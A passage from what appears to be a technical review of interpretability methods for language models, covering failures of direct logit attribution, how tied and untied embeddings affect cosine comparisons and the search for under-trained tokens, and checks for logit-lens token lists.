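u · (w_j − w̄) / r

to the score of token j relative to the average token. Here w̄ is the average column of W_U and r is the divisor of the final normalization. The arithmetic is exact for a given run, but it says nothing about what later layers do in response to u.

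Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear failure in a four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that six heads in the third layer mostly erase. To measure this, they used the projection ratio, which gives the share of a vector b that is present in another vector a:

projection ratio = a · b / |b|²

Together, the six heads wrote back a median of about 91% of the first head's output with the opposite sign (a ratio of −0.91). When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the first head's output, most of the erasure disappeared.

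Attribution nevertheless assigns large effects to the first head. For example, after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with input from unrelated texts, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it wasn't using the sentence to choose between the words. Most of its apparent support for "bottom" was output that later heads would remove.

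The model has untied embeddings, so tying didn't cause this failure, but the layers of a tied model have one more thing to erase. A component that removes the current token's embedding also lowers that token's score, so attribution can make this routine cleanup look like evidence against repeating the word. Attribution can also credit the embedding itself for a prediction. In 12% of the predictions Oskin tested, the model gave the same answer with every head and neuron at that position set to zero.

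Even without erasure, attribution can poorly predict the effect of removing a component. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the amount their contributions implied, because the remaining components made up the difference. Attribution results also depend on how contributions are counted. A median of 53 components accounted for 90% of the net score, but it took nearly 24,000 to reach 90% when contributions were summed by absolute value.

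### Comparing token vectors

Cosines and nearest neighbours seem easy to interpret, but a comparison between tied and untied models may compare two different roles. *Representational Capacity* calculates the mean cosine between token embeddings plus two standard deviations, and treats higher cosines as signs of a real relationship. This threshold is above 0.2 for one group of models and below 0.1 for another. Almost all the models in the high group are tied:

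| Model | Embeddings | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tied | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untied | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | Tied | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untied | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Tied | 0.07 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Untied | 0.28 |

The last two rows are exceptions, so tying alone doesn't determine the threshold. A larger problem is that the figures for untied models describe only their input tables, which can stay close to their random starting values, while the figures for tied models describe a table that also produces the logits. When Kulkarni and colleagues compared output tables in matched models, the tied ones were slightly more even. The high thresholds may therefore reflect the output role more than any harm from sharing. *Representational Capacity* itself notes that the cosines in tied tables follow the pattern of untied output tables.

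Neighbour lists are similarly ambiguous. Two tokens can be close because they have similar effects on the layers or because they are likely in similar contexts, and in a tied model the output role probably has more influence on the list. However, Shravan found that tokens with similar spellings cluster together in both tied and untied models, so these clusters aren't evidence that tying affected the embeddings.

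### Finding under-trained tokens

Tying removes a useful signal for finding tokens that almost never occur in a model's training text. A tokenizer can contain such tokens, and they can make the model produce nonsense. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space before it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents automatic ways to find such tokens.

In an untied model, the input row of a token that never appears gets no gradient, so any weight decay shrinks it towards zero, and its short length identifies the token as unused. In a tied model, the output gradient keeps changing the row, so Land and Bartolo use its direction instead. That gradient pushes the rows of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Their method averages the rows of some known unused tokens, which someone has to choose by hand, and ranks the other tokens by their cosine distance from that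 average.

The researchers checked the top 2% of candidates with three prompts that should make a model repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all three:

| Model | Embeddings | Found by output direction | Found by centred output direction | Found by input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B v1.7 | Untied | 177 | 178 | 175 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Untied | 63 | 54 | 53 |
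| GPT-2 Medium | Tied | 49 | 49 | – |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 3,161 | 3,310 | – |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 800 | 802 | – |

In the two untied models, output direction worked at least as well as input length. Tying therefore makes the search less convenient but not obviously less accurate. Input length can also fail in an untied model. The first version of OLMo, for example, didn't apply weight decay to its embeddings, so unused rows didn't shrink.

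Tying hides the difference between a token's role as an input and its role as a prediction. For example, a marker that starts every text appears often as an input but never as a prediction. An untied model has a well-trained input row and an unused output column for this marker, while a tied model has only one vector, which mixes the two signals.

The Gemma results also show that cosines can still be useful when embeddings share a large offset. The threshold in *Representational Capacity* is 0.999 for Gemma 7B, which makes a fixed cutoff useless. But Land and Bartolo's method needs only a ranking, so subtracting the average row hardly changed how many under-trained tokens they found.

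### Factorized models

None of these studies tests a factorized model, but some differences seem to follow from the algebra. If W_U has rank r, projecting weights through it shows only the part of each vector that lies in an r-dimensional subspace. Logit attribution assigns zero to a component whose output is orthogonal to that subspace, even if later layers use that output or it changes the final normalization.

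The search for unused tokens may still work with a factorized input table W_E = AB. If weight decay shrinks an unused token's row of A to zero, the token's vector in the residual stream is also zero, whatever B is. The search stops working if the output layer shares A, because the output gradient then changes the row, as in an ordinary tied model.

### Checks for token lists

In a tied model, the most useful check is to subtract the input token's own contribution. Suppose the current token is "New", which enters as (2, 0), and the layers so far have added (0, 1). The state is then (2, 1):

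| Token | Shared vector | Score from the state | Score without "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| York | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| the | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The logit lens ranks "New" first, but the layers' own updates favour "York". Subtracting the embedding raises the probability of "York" from 26% to 47%, with the normalization's divisor fixed at its original value of about 1.58.

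Subtracting the whole embedding would be a mistake if the layers had already removed it. If the state were (0, 1), the lens would already rank "York" first, and subtracting (2, 0) would give (−2, 1) and put "the" on top. The projection ratio gives the share of the embedding to subtract, which is 1 for the state (2, 1) and 0 for (0, 1). But removing that share always leaves "New" with a score of zero, which would hide a real prediction that the word will repeat, so it is best to report the list both with and without the subtraction.

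It is easier to tell whether a state represents an input token or predicts an output token in an untied model, because the state can be scored against two separate tables. If it scores highly for "cat" against W_E but not against W_U, it probably still represents the input. The opposite pattern suggests a prediction. This check works only where the state's coordinates are close to those of one of the tables, so a low score against both doesn't show that the information is missing.

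Centring W_U matters most for attribution and cosine similarities. Without it, a component that raises every logit equally seems to support whichever token the researcher picks. In a tied model, researchers should centre a separate copy of W_U and leave the input embedding table unchanged. Centring had no consistent benefit for rankings such as the one Land and Bartolo used.

Researchers should also repeat the analysis without the few largest coordinates. If the neighbours or top tokens change completely, the original result depended mainly on those coordinates. The full analysis still matters, since the model may use the large coordinates to favour common words. Both analyses should use the divisor from the full state, so that removing coordinates doesn't rescale the rest.

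As with the lenses, only an intervention can show that the model uses what a token list describes. If it does, removing the state's component along the direction, or replacing it with the component from another text, should change the output more than an equally large change in a random direction. Oskin recommends measuring the gap between the logits of the predicted token and the highest-scoring alternative, because removing components also changes the final normalization and can shift all the logits together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the model may still use the information even if the intervention has no effect, because another part of the state may contain a copy.
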